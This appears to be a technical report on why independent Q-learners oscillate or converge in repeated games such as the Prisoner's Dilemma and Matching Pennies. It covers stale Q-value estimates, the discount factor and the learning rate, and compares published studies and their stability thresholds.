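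At first all four Q-values rise, because the rewards are better than the starting estimates. For agent 1, cooperation earns 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 on average and defection earns 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so the Q-value for defection rises about twice as fast. Both agents begin to defect more often and so update cooperation less often, which widens the difference further. Agent 2, which started out slightly more likely to defect, soon defects almost all the time.

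Agent 1's targets are now 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection, which imply cooperating with probability 0.27. At that rate, agent 1 tries both actions often enough to keep both estimates up to date, so it reaches that probability and stays there.

Agent 2 now faces an opponent that cooperates 27% of the time. Always defecting earns it 1 + 4 × 0.27 = 2.08 per step, for a discounted return of 2.08/(1 − 0.8), or about 10.4. Cooperating once and then always defecting returns 3 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 10.4, or about 9.1.

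| | Target for cooperation | Target for defection | Cooperation probability at these targets | Actual cooperation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 4 | 5 | 0.27 | about 0.27 |
| **Agent 2** | 9.1 | 10.4 | 0.22 | near 0 |

Agent 2 should therefore cooperate about a fifth of the time. But it hardly cooperates, because its Q-value for defection has reached its target while its Q-value for cooperation is still far below its own.

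A rough calculation with the model shows why the delay is so long. Suppose agent 2's Q-value for defection is 10.4 and its Q-value for cooperation is still 2. With a difference of 8.4, agent 2 cooperates about once in 4,400 steps. When it does, the update target averages 9.1, but with α = 0.01 the update closes only a hundredth of the gap and raises the estimate by 0.07. At an estimate of 5, agent 2 cooperates about once in 220 steps, and at 8 about once in 12. If agent 1's policy doesn't change, the estimate takes roughly 75,000 steps to rise from 2 to 9, and more than half of those steps are spent getting from 2 to 3.

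In the actual run, the policies barely moved until about step 70,000. Goll and colleagues call this a metastable phase, meaning a long period of near-constant behaviour that is not an equilibrium and eventually ends. (From starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the agents first cooperated for about two million steps.)

The phase ends when agent 2's estimate for cooperation has nearly caught up and agent 2 begins to cooperate more. If its probability of cooperating reaches 0.2, agent 1's targets rise from 4 and 5 to 7.8 and 9. Since the two targets rise by similar amounts, the probability with which agent 1 should cooperate falls only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23.

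But agent 1 doesn't update its two Q-values equally often. The new evidence is 0.6 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 for cooperation and 1.8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 for defection, which is 0.6 and 0.8 above the old estimates. Agent 1 defects 73% of the time, so on average its Q-value for defection rises 3.6 times as fast. If the Q-value for defection reached 9 while the one for cooperation was still 5, agent 1 would cooperate less than 2% of the time. Its policy overshoots the correct one by a wide margin, and agent 1 then rarely collects the evidence that would correct it.

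Agent 2 now faces an opponent that almost always defects, so its targets fall from 9.1 and 10.4 towards 4 and 5. Because it still defects more often than not, its Q-value for defection falls first. This narrows the difference between its two Q-values, so its probability of cooperating jumps.

The agents have now swapped roles. Agent 2 cooperates some of the time and keeps both of its estimates fairly current, while agent 1 almost always defects and has an outdated estimate for cooperation. When agent 1's estimate catches up, the roles swap again. Later cycles are shorter than the first wait. In the rough calculation above, an estimate's climb takes about 8,000 steps if it starts at 5, compared with 75,000 if it starts at 2. In the run, the oscillation continued as long as the agents kept learning.

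When both agents in the model start with identical Q-values, they always move together and eventually settle at the quantal response equilibrium, where each cooperates with probability 0.227. With γ = 0.8, any difference between their starting policies, however small, leads to the oscillation instead. Real Q-learners choose their actions at random, so they soon differ even if they start out the same.

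### The argument in steps

The explanation rests on four premises:

1. An agent updates only the Q-value of the action it takes.
2. Under Boltzmann choice, an agent very rarely takes an action whose Q-value is far below that of the alternative.
3. A change in one agent's policy moves both of the other agent's correct Q-values.
4. Both agents are learning.

The first two premises imply that an agent's Q-value for its usual action adjusts to a change quickly, while its Q-value for the other action lags. Boltzmann choice depends on the difference between the two, so the agent's policy is wrong until the slower estimate catches up. The wrong policy moves the other agent's targets (third premise). The other agent then adapts to that policy, with its own lag, and moves the first agent's targets (fourth premise).

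The premises establish lag, but not that the oscillation will last. The agents would eventually settle if each disturbance were smaller than the one before. In this game they do settle when γ = 0, even though they still update unequally. Goll and colleagues needed a separate stability calculation to show that the disturbances persist at γ = 0.8.

When an opponent goes from always defecting to always cooperating, both correct Q-values rise by about 20, but the difference between them only grows from 1 to 2. An agent that kept both estimates current would therefore adjust its policy modestly, but if it updates one estimate and neglects the other, the difference can temporarily reach nearly 20.

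### Why earlier models predicted quick convergence

Researchers had modelled independent Q-learning as a deterministic system long before 2025, and their models showed no oscillation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best-known one comes from Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*. It describes how an agent's policy changes in continuous time:

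dπ(a)/dt = (α/T) π(a) [r̄(a) − R] + α π(a) Σ π(b) ln(π(b)/π(a))

R is the agent's average reward under its current policy, and the sum runs over all its actions b. The first term makes an agent more likely to take actions that earn more than its average. Biologists use the same expression, the replicator equation, to describe how successful types spread through a population. The second term represents exploration and pushes the action probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps rare types in a population.

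Neither Q-values nor γ appear in the equation. As Goll and colleagues point out, they drop out because the derivation assumes, without stating it, that an agent updates all its Q-values at every step. The effect is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let d be the Q-value of defection minus that of cooperation. If the agent updates both, γ max Q cancels in the difference:

d ← d + α(1 + p − d)

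Here 1 + p is defection's advantage in average reward. With α = 0.01, d covers 1% of the remaining distance to 1 + p at each step, so only about 5% of the original distance is left after 300 steps. The other agent's p is also changing, but this has little influence on d. At T = 1, a change in one agent's d changes its own probability of cooperating, and therefore the other agent's target for d, by at most a quarter as much. Disturbances therefore shrink each time they pass from one agent to the other, and both agents reach the equilibrium of 0.227 within a few hundred steps, whatever the value of γ.

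In ordinary Q-learning, the factors π(a) differ between the two actions, so γ max Q does not cancel and the policies alone no longer determine what happens next. Goll and colleagues tested this by starting agents with the same policies but different overall levels of Q-values, either near 0 or near 25, the highest long-run reward possible. Agents that started near 0 often went straight to extreme policies, whereas those that started near 25 first moved towards choosing each action half the time. The earlier models predict no such difference. It arises because, at 25, whichever action an agent takes earns less than expected, so that action's Q-value falls and the agent turns to the other action, which keeps the updates balanced. At γ = 0.8, the agents that started high skipped the metastable phases but still ended up oscillating.

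Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls, a co-creator of the 2003 model, identified the discrepancy in 2010. Many later papers acknowledged it, but Goll and colleagues list several that did not, including *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*. The correction now appears in reference works such as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which gives the equation as a theorem about agents that update all their Q-values simultaneously and adds that it is only an approximation for plain Q-learning.

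### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

Kaisers and Tuyls responded to the discrepancy by changing the algorithm to fit the model, because they considered the model's behaviour more stable and more desirable. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning still updates only the action taken, but makes the update larger if the agent takes that action rarely:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α min(β/π(a), 1) [r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

The new parameter β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α and β are both 0.01. An action with probability 0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.02, and an action with probability 0.02 gets a multiplier of 0.5. The agent takes the second action 25 times less often but learns 25 times as much from it each time, so on average both Q-values close the same fraction of their gaps per step, αβ = 0.0001. The agent still updates only the action it takes, but a rare action no longer lags on average.

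The minimum keeps the effective learning rate from exceeding α, and it also limits the correction. An action with probability 0.001 would need a multiplier of 10 but gets only 1, so the agent learns about it ten times too slowly. This limit would not matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs above, because if both Q-values keep pace, the difference between them stays below 2, and at T = 1 the probability of cooperating stays above 0.11. A bigger drawback is that learning with these settings takes tens of thousands of steps, compared with a few hundred in the earlier model, unless the programmer raises α.

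Hernandez-Leal and colleagues group this algorithm with two others that equalize learning speeds. One is individual Q-learning, in which David Leslie and Edmund Collins had already studied the same kind of adjustment in 2005. The other, repeated-update Q-learning, has a similar effect because it repeats the update for rarely chosen actions. Equal speeds make proofs possible, and Leslie and Collins showed that agents playing a zero-sum game, such as Matching Pennies, converge to what this report calls a quantal response equilibrium. Later work covered games with two agents and two actions. These proofs assume infinitely many interactions, infinitely small learning rates, or both.

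### Batch learning

In batch Q-learning, the agents play K rounds without changing their policies. Each agent then averages the evidence it collected for each action and updates the Q-values of all the actions it tried. When K = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. As K grows, each agent becomes almost certain to try every action in the batch, so it updates all its Q-values together.

In batch learning, an agent no longer updates only one action at a time. The other agents' policies also stay fixed during each batch, so all the evidence an agent gathers in it reflects the same policies, and the targets move only between batches.

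The rarer an agent's rarest action is, the larger the batch has to be. If an agent cooperates with probability 0.001, a batch of 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of containing no cooperation. Goll and colleagues cite good agreement between the simultaneous-update model and batch learning for batch sizes K between about 1,000 and 10,000, but not for smaller batches.

That evidence comes from Barfuss (2021). *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* compared the model with a batch algorithm in games with two states. In one, two agents choose between a safe action and a risky one that can cause their shared environment to collapse. The model predicts that both learn to play safe. With K = 50, their behaviour in the intact environment looked random. With K = 500 it followed the model well, and with K = 5,000 it matched the model almost perfectly. Each run had 100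 policy updates, so runs with the largest batches required 500,000 rounds of play. Barfuss described the algorithm as highly data-inefficient and intended it only for understanding the equations.

Barfuss also concluded that the equations, although derived from independent learners, describe agents that behave as if they had a perfect model of their environment and of the other agents' current policies. An ordinary independent learner has neither, so its behaviour can be very different from what the equations predict.

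### Is the oscillation an artefact of one algorithm?

Goll and colleagues show that in this Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is stable at every temperature and discount factor when agents update all actions together. For this game, that result gives considerable support to the argument that the oscillation is a flaw in ordinary Q-learning and has little to do with several agents learning at once.

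Goll and colleagues reply that batch learning, frequency adjustment and other ways of choosing actions are "symptomatic treatments". These methods can reduce the lag, but they don't remove what Goll and colleagues regard as the root cause, which is that each agent's rewards depend on policies that other agents are changing. This is consistent with the premises above. If agent 2 stopped learning, agent 1 would still update unequally, but its targets would stay still and its slower estimate would eventually catch up. Oscillation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires both unequal updating and a second learner.

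Unequal updating also matters outside Boltzmann Q-learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proves that when agents use the same greedy learning rule in any Prisoner's Dilemma, learning at different rates about different actions can couple their learning in a way that sustains cooperation. Equal rates across actions are sufficient to prevent this. Goll and colleagues mention ε-greedy choice as one remedy, but it reduces the inequality without removing it. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time, so that action's estimate never goes thousands of steps without an update. However, the agent still updates its estimate of the better-looking action 19 times as often.

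Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found a similar contrast in a simulated market. When pricing algorithms learned only about the price they had charged, prices could end up close to monopoly levels. When the algorithms also calculated what other prices would have earned and updated their estimates for those prices, prices could become competitive. The study examined price levels rather than oscillation, but here too the update rule changed the outcome of learning. The second kind of algorithm must calculate the rewards of actions it did not take, which requires information that an independent learner usually lacks.

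The best evidence for Goll and colleagues' reply is that even a batch learner can oscillate. Barfuss tested a version of Matching Pennies in which a kicker and a goalkeeper each choose left or right, and certain choices by agent 1 make the agents swap roles. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.75 and a temperature of 0.04, the model's policies spiralled into the equilibrium, where both agents choose each side half the time. With α = 0.02, γ = 0.55 and a temperature of about 0.022, they followed a closed loop, and a batch learner with K = 5,000 followed the same loop. Stale Q-values cannot explain this cycling, because the batches were large enough to keep every estimate up to date and each agent was responding accurately to a policy that the other was about to change.

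## The discount factor

Goll and colleagues' two Q-learners settled in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the discount factor γ was 0 and oscillated when it was 0.8, although the payoffs, α, T and the equilibrium were the same. A higher γ gives future reward more weight, but it also makes an agent's correct Q-values change more whenever another agent changes its policy.

### Why the target moves further

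Suppose one agent changes its policy, and this raises a second agent's reward by d at every future step, whichever action the second agent takes. The long-run value of each of the second agent's actions then rises by d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). This is 2d at γ = 0.5, 5d at γ = 0.8 and 20d at γ = 0.95.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rewards rise by slightly different amounts. If the other agent's probability of cooperating goes up by 0.1, the average reward rises by 0.4 for defection and by 0.3 for cooperation. Both correct Q-values also include the discounted value of defecting from the next step on, which grows with γ:

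| γ | Rise in correct Q-value for defection | Rise in correct Q-value for cooperation | Correct change in the difference | Peak change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

Because the agent updates defection's Q-value more often than cooperation's, the part of the rise that both share appears for a while as a false difference between them. It would cancel if the agent updated both together. The last column shows the peak difference in Goll and colleagues' model if the agent starts at the equilibrium for T = 1 and keeps cooperating 22.7% of the time while its estimates adjust. At γ = 0.8, the peak would lower the agent's probability of cooperating to 0.15, when the correct value is 0.21. In a real run, the agent would cooperate less as the difference widened,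 which would widen it further.

The peak grows more slowly than 1/(1 − γ) because the estimate for cooperation is rising too. But a high γ also prolongs the error. Each update moves the estimate for defection toward a target that includes that same out-of-date estimate, so one update closes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the distance to the correct long-run value. With α = 0.01, this fraction is 1% at γ = 0, 0.2% at γ = 0.8 and 0.05% at γ = 0.95.

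### Where the equilibrium loses its stability

To find out when these errors die away, Goll and colleagues calculated how their model responds to a small disturbance to the four Q-values at equilibrium, using α = 0.01. At T = 1, the equilibrium cooperation probability stays at 0.227 as γ rises, but the equilibrium's stability changes twice.

Below a γ of about 0.75, the equilibrium is stable. The agents still overshoot, but each swing is smaller than the one before, so they spiral inwards. Above 0.75, swings near the equilibrium grow, and agents that start with different policies end up on a limit cycle, a closed loop around the equilibrium. Mathematicians call this change a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Here it is supercritical, which means that the loop attracts nearby trajectories and is small when γ is just above the critical value.

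When the discount factor is above about 0.95, the equilibrium becomes a saddle, which attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others. If the agents' policies differ slightly, they move apart directly instead of spiralling.

The first threshold follows from the model's equations. Let p be the equilibrium probability of cooperating, and let s = p(1 − p)/T, which is how much that probability changes per unit of difference between an agent's Q-values. Now disturb the two agents by equal and opposite amounts. For a small α, the disturbance dies out only if

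γ < 1 − 4s + p(1 + 3s)/(1 − p)

The 4 and the 3 are the rates at which the average rewards for defection and cooperation rise with the other agent's probability of cooperating. At T = 1, p is 0.227 and s is about 0.175, so the right-hand side is about 0.75.

If the disturbance is the same for both agents, it dies out at any γ below 1. This is why identical agents in the model reach the equilibrium even at γ = 0.8, although they needed at least 40 million steps when both started by cooperating with probability 0.9 (Goll and colleagues give 40 million in one place and four billion in another). At γ = 0.97, the same start left them near full cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation.

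The thresholds depend on temperature. At T = 0.3, where p is 0.03, the equilibrium in the equations loses stability at a γ of about 0.64 and becomes a saddle at about 0.79. At T = 10, p is 0.46 and the right-hand side of the condition is about 1.8, so the equilibrium is stable for every permitted γ.

These figures describe how a deterministic model responds to small disturbances. Goll and colleagues compared the model with the actual algorithm at γ = 0 and γ = 0.8, using five runs from each starting point, and the outcomes matched. This supports the claim that raising γ destabilizes the equilibrium, but the exact threshold of 0.75 comes from the model.

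### Deep Q-networks in Matching Pennies

*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) reports the opposite effect. In pairs of independent deep Q-networks trained on Matching Pennies, the cycling faded as γ approached 1.

Their aim was to study the noisy learning of individual agents without averaging the noise away. They used four one-state games and Simple Spread, a task in which three agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. After discarding the early part of each run, they treated the agents' learned parameters as the state of a dynamical system and measured three things:

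- The *spread* of the parameters is a single number that summarizes how much they vary and how far they vary together. A low value suggests that learning has settled.
- The *largest Lyapunov exponent* comes from pairs of similar states at different times in the same run.
- The *correlation dimension* describes the shape that the states trace out. The share of pairs of states closer together than a small distance r grows roughly as r to the power D, and D is the dimension. It is about 0 for a point and about 1 for a closed loop, while a non-integer value above 1 is a sign of chaos.

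The results for deep Q-networks, over eight random seeds with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Game | Spread | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 ± 0.041 | about 0 | 0.438 ± 0.042 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 ± 0.103 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 1.154 ± 0.075 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 ± 0.068 | about 0 | 0.628 ± 0.050 |
| Chicken | 0.118 ± 0.022 | about 0 | 0.760 ± 0.034 |
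| Simple Spread | 0.956 ± 0.015 | about 0 | 0.441 ± 0.064 |

Matching Pennies is the clear exception. Its positive exponent and non-integer dimension would suggest chaos by the study's own criteria, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the behavior as cycling because the runs revisited similar states at regular intervals. Their reading is reasonable because noise alone can drive similar states apart, so a small positive exponent from a noisy run is weak evidence of chaos.

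Rudd-Jones and colleagues do not report the γ or learning rate for their Prisoner's Dilemma result, so it may not contradict Goll and colleagues, even though the payoffs were the same and the networks settled.

In the test of γ, the agents chose actions ε-greedily. The exploration rate ε started at 0.9 and fell exponentially to a final value, and the researchers varied both this value and γ. With a final ε of 0, learning in Matching Pennies converged to a fixed point, and both the exponent and the dimension fell towards 0. A small positive final ε produced cycles, and larger values made the pattern less distinct.

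Less cycling does not necessarily mean that the agents settled, however. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also plotted when single runs returned to earlier states, for each combination of γ (0.5 or 0.99) and final ε (0 or 0.4). The four plots ranged from a clear limit cycle to almost pure noise, and one showed signs of early chaos. Learning could also stop at a fixed point that was not an equilibrium, with both players always showing the same side of their coins.

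### What might explain the reversal

Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite Goll and colleagues but don't discuss the opposite results. No experiment has isolated the cause, and the studies differ in several ways that could matter.

One difference is the game. At the Prisoner's Dilemma equilibrium for T = 1, each agent updates defection 3.4 times as often as cooperation, but at the Matching Pennies equilibrium it updates heads and tails equally often. If Goll and colleagues' model is applied to Matching Pennies, γ therefore cancels out of the policy dynamics near the equilibrium. This could explain why a high γ did no harm in Matching Pennies, but not why it reduced the cycling.

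Unlike a Boltzmann agent, an ε-greedy agent changes its policy only when the order of its Q-values reverses, so small errors don't move the other agents' targets. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that an equilibrium is therefore stable under slow ε-greedy Q-learning for every γ below 1 if each agent's preferred action is strictly better than its alternatives, given what the others do. Mutual defection in Goll and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, so replacing Boltzmann choice with ε-greedy choice is enough to stop a high γ from destabilizing it. The theorem does not cover Matching Pennies, which has no equilibrium of this kind.

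A third difference is between tables and networks. A network's weights usually influence both Q-values, so evidence about one action also changes the estimate for the other. Deep Q-networks normally learn from stored experience as well, so the estimate for an action can change even if the agent hasn't taken it recently. Both features could reduce the lag that a high γ aggravates, but they could also introduce new errors.

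Goll and colleagues kept the temperature constant and tested whether a known equilibrium was stable, whereas Rudd-Jones and colleagues reduced exploration during training and measured patterns in noisy runs.

Researchers have found that the discount factor can have effects in both directions, even in very similar two-state versions of Matching Pennies, where some of the first player's choices make the players swap roles. Changing the game alone would therefore not settle which effect to expect.

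Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, studied Q-learning with unlimited batches, in which agents update all their Q-values together. With α = 0.8 and T = 0.2, the agents cycled when γ was low and converged once it was slightly above 0.5. But Barfuss and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 1 − γ, a common way to keep Q-values on the same scale as rewards. This removes the amplification, since a lasting change of d in reward then shifts long-run value by d at any γ. It also makes immediate rewards small relative to the temperature, which is equivalent to using unscaled rewards with a temperature of T/(1 − γ). That temperature rises from 0.22 at γ = 0.1 to 2 at γ = 0.9, so the agents may have converged because they explored more rather than because they gave future rewards more weight.

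*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used actor-critic learners, which store a policy (the actor) separately from their value estimates (the critic). The critic learned 100,000 times as fast as the actor, so its estimates stayed close to correct, and outdated estimates could not be the main cause of any instability. Without exploration, the policies moved in closed cycles at γ = 0 and became chaotic at high γ. Adding a reward for randomness with a weight of 0.1 made the Lyapunov exponent negative across the range of γ.

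Here γ can amplify a real difference between actions. An action can lead to a better or worse state, so its effect on future reward doesn't cancel. Geng and colleagues show that two actions' values can differ by as much as 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. This upper limit rises from 4R at γ = 0.5 to 40R at γ = 0.95, though the actual difference can be smaller.

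| Study | Game | Learner and exploration | Effect of raising γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goll and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, one state | Tabular Q-learning, Boltzmann choice at T = 1 | Equilibrium becomes unstable at about 0.75 |
| Rudd-Jones and colleagues | Matching Pennies, one state | Deep Q-networks, ε-greedy choice with falling ε | Cycling fades |
| Barfuss and colleagues | Matching Pennies, two states | Batch Q-learning with rescaled rewards, Boltzmann choice at T = 0.2 | Cycling ends slightly above 0.5 |
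| Geng and colleagues | Matching Pennies, two states | Actor-critic, no exploration | Cycles give way to chaos |
| Geng and colleagues | Matching Pennies, two states | Actor-critic, exploration weight of 0.1 | Learning remains stable |

Whether a high γ stabilizes or destabilizes learning therefore depends on both the game and the algorithm.

### Does γ belong in a one-state game?

The instability that Goll and colleagues found may seem to result from an unnecessary choice to use a nonzero discount factor. Their agents have no memory and always return to the same state, so an agent's current action has no direct effect on its later opportunities. Against any fixed opponent, the best action is therefore the same for every γ. The discount factor only affects how the agents learn, and a programmer could set it to 0 without losing anything.

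Goll and colleagues accept that including γ in this setting is "debatable". They keep it partly because it is a defining part of Q-learning. They also expect similar behaviour in games with two states if the environment rarely moves from one to the other. They did not test this, but it is plausible because such a game looks like a one-state game for long periods.

The objection is right that there is little reason to use a high γ if the programmer knows that the game has one state and the agents have no memory. But it is a much weaker reason to dismiss the result, because programmers often use Q-learning when they don't know how an environment works. If actions do affect the future, an agent with γ set to 0 ignores the later rewards they lead to.

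### When actions affect the future

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues calculated how high γ must be for cooperation to be a stable outcome of learning. Most of their examples use a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent a larger benefit b. The thresholds below assume that agents explore very rarely.

Suppose first that each agent remembers the previous round. Under a strategy called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent cooperates if both made the same choice last time and defects if they made different choices. If both agents follow this strategy and one defects once, the defector gains c in that round but loses b − c in the next, when both defect. Both then cooperate again. Defecting therefore lowers the defector's discounted return if γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25.

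Cooperation can also depend on the environment. In another of their games, the benefit of cooperation is 5 in a productive state and 2 in a degraded one, and any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round. If both agents otherwise cooperate, defecting once gains an agent 1 now but loses it 3 in the next round, so cooperation is stable when γ is above 1/3. In a third example, agents cooperate only with partners in good standing and can see a partner's reputation with probability q. Cooperation is then stable when γq > c/b.

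Larger groups need a higher discount factor γ to sustain cooperation, because each member has less influence on what happens next. Geng and colleagues studied a game in which members pay into a common pool that is multiplied by 2.8 in a good state or 1.2 in a bad one, then shared equally. Under their formula, groups of four can sustain cooperation in both states only if γ is above 0.75, and groups of five cannot do so at any γ.

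Geng and colleagues tested these predictions with ε-greedy Q-learners that began by defecting. They used γ = 0.999, updated the Q-values in batches of 64 experiences, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agents learned to cooperate in the memory, reputation and changing-environment games, as well as in small groups. So cooperation can be stable with a very high γ, at least for these games and this algorithm.

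However, a high γ doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the game with memory, mutual defection is also stable at every γ, and the agents escaped it because small batches made their learning noisy. A higher γ can even make a cooperative strategy unstable. Under Grim Trigger, an agent cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, this strategy is stable only for γ between about 0.23 and 0.89. Above that range, an agent does better by cooperating again after a breakdown, since its partner might cooperate through exploration in the same round and so restore cooperation.

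The agents' initial policies can matter as much as γ. Barfuss and colleagues used a two-state game in which the agents earned most by taking turns to exploit each other. When one agent's initial probability of cooperating was 0.51 and the other's was 0.49, with the values swapped in the second state, Q-learners learned to take turns if γ was above a critical value. When all the probabilities were exactly 0.5, they did not come close to doing so at any γ.

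Lowering γ to stabilize learning can thus change what the agents learn. In the game with the degraded state, agents with γ below 1/3 would gain by defecting, so even perfectly stable learning could not sustain full cooperation.

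## The learning rate

In a group of independent learners, the learning rate α sets how fast an agent's Q-values follow their targets. It also affects how fast the agent moves the other agents' targets, because its policy depends on its Q-values. Raising α for all agents therefore helps each one track its targets but also makes those targets move faster. The rival of the fast-learning seller in Vidal and Durfee's market faced this second effect.

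### Memory, lag and noise

Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate, so evidence from k updates ago has weight α(1 − α)^k in the current estimate. With α = 0.1, the latest reward counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and one from ten updates earlier for 3.5%. If the correct value suddenly changes, ten updates close about 65% of the gap. With α = 0.01, it takes 100 updates to close 63%. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) therefore treats 1/α as the number of observations an agent expects to need. An action's estimate is updated only when the agent takes that action, so for an action taken 5% of the time, 1/α updates take about 20/α steps.

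Carissimo and colleagues describe a tension in choosing α between a small value, which suits random rewards because it averages over many of them, and a large value, which suits a moving target.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for an agent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0. Suppose its opponent cooperates about half the time, so the agent's rewards are 5 or 1, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the opponent's probability of cooperating is rising by 0.001 per update, which raises the average reward by 0.004. The agent's estimate then trails the correct value by 0.004/α and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2√(α/(2 − α)):

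| α | Lag | Noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The error is smallest when α is about 0.025. If the opponent changed ten times as fast, the best α would be about 0.11.

This calculation assumes that the target's speed does not depend on α, which is reasonable when one agent chooses its own α. The assumption fails when a programmer sets α for all agents, because raising α then makes the other agents change faster too.

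### A threshold in Matching Pennies

Matching Pennies is simple enough to show exactly when this feedback becomes unstable. The threshold derived here is an original calculation, not a published result. The calculation assumes that γ = 0 and that both players update both of their Q-values every round using average rewards, which removes the effects of noise and unequal updating.

Let d₁ be the first player's Q-value for heads minus its Q-value for tails, and d₂ the same difference for the second player. Both are 0 at the equilibrium. If d₂ rises slightly above 0, Boltzmann choice makes the second player show heads with probability of about 1/2 + d₂/(4T). Heads then earns the first player d₂/(2T) on average and tails loses the same amount, so the correct value of d₁ is d₂/T. The second player wants the coins to differ, so the correct value of d₂ is −d₁/T. Each round therefore changes the two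 differences as follows:

d₁ ← (1 − α)d₁ + (α/T)d₂

d₂ ← (1 − α)d₂ − (α/T)d₁

The factor 1 − α pulls both players back towards the equilibrium as they forget old evidence. The terms with α/T pass each player's deviation on to the other, with opposite signs, which makes the pair circle the equilibrium. The eigenvalues of this system, the numbers that describe how far a small deviation turns and grows in one step, are 1 − α ± iα/T. One step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by their size, √((1 − α)² + α²/T²). The players settle only if this is below 1, which requires

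α < 2T²/(1 + T²)

The limit on α is 0.4 at T = 0.5 and about 0.0198 at T = 0.1. For temperatures above 1 it exceeds 1, so every permitted α is below it. At T = 0.1, a small deviation shrinks by about 0.5% a step with α = 0.01 but grows by about 7% a step with α = 0.05. The deviation can't grow forever, because the rewards keep all Q-values between −1 and 1, so the players keep circling at some distance from the equilibrium.

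Low temperatures are dangerous here because they make policies sensitive to small differences in Q-values. At T = 0.1, a difference of 0.02 between one player's Q-values raises its probability of heads to 0.55, which changes the correct difference between the other player's Q-values by 0.2, ten times as much.

The step size matters because each update moves the players in a straight line while the path they are following curves, so they end up slightly too far out. In one step, forgetting reduces the squared distance from the equilibrium by a fraction 2α, and the overshoot increases it by a fraction α²(1 + 1/T²). Halving α halves the reduction but cuts the increase to a quarter, so the players always converge in this game if α is small enough. Convergence is fastest when α is half the limit, or just under 0.01 at T = 0.1, and is much slower when α is far below that. With α = 0.001, a deviation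 shrinks by only 0.1% a step.

An ordinary Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the side of the coin it has just shown. Near the equilibrium, each Q-value is therefore updated about half as often, which doubles the limits in Goll and colleagues' model to 0.8 and about 0.04. But random rewards also make real learners' Q-values fluctuate. Even against an opponent that always plays each side with probability 0.5, the difference between the Q-values of a learner with α = 0.01 would fluctuate by about 0.1. At T = 0.1, that is enough to raise its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.73. Staying below the threshold stops the players from driving each other away from the equilibrium, but it doesn't ensure that they play close to it.

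### Cycles and chaos in congestion games

In a congestion game, each agent picks a road (or some other shared resource) that gets slower as more agents use it. If one agent at a time switches to a faster road, the switching eventually stops at a Nash equilibrium. But if two agents on the same road switch to an empty one at the same time, they meet again there and can keep switching back and forth.

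Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that learners can get stuck in this way. Their agents know what every road would have cost them on average and use the multiplicative weights update. An agent multiplies its probability of taking each road by (1 − η)^cost, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. (The papers on this subject call it ε, which has nothing to do with ε-greedy choice.)

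The multiplicative weights rule is closely related to Boltzmann Q-learning. When a Q-learner updates all its Q-values together, a reward advantage of 1 for an action adds α/T to the log-odds of choosing it. Under multiplicative weights, a cost advantage of 1 adds ln(1/(1 − η)). The main difference is that a Q-learner also reduces its old estimates by a fraction α at every update, while multiplicative weights keeps the full effect of all past costs.

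In the first example, two agents choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is half its number of users. Both agents start with the same probabilities and have η = 1 − e^−10, which is almost 1. From almost every starting point, they approach a two-step cycle in which each takes the first road with a probability of about 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. In the second example, one road's delay is 1.4 times the other's for the same load, and η = 1 − e^−40. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this system has cycles of every length and is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

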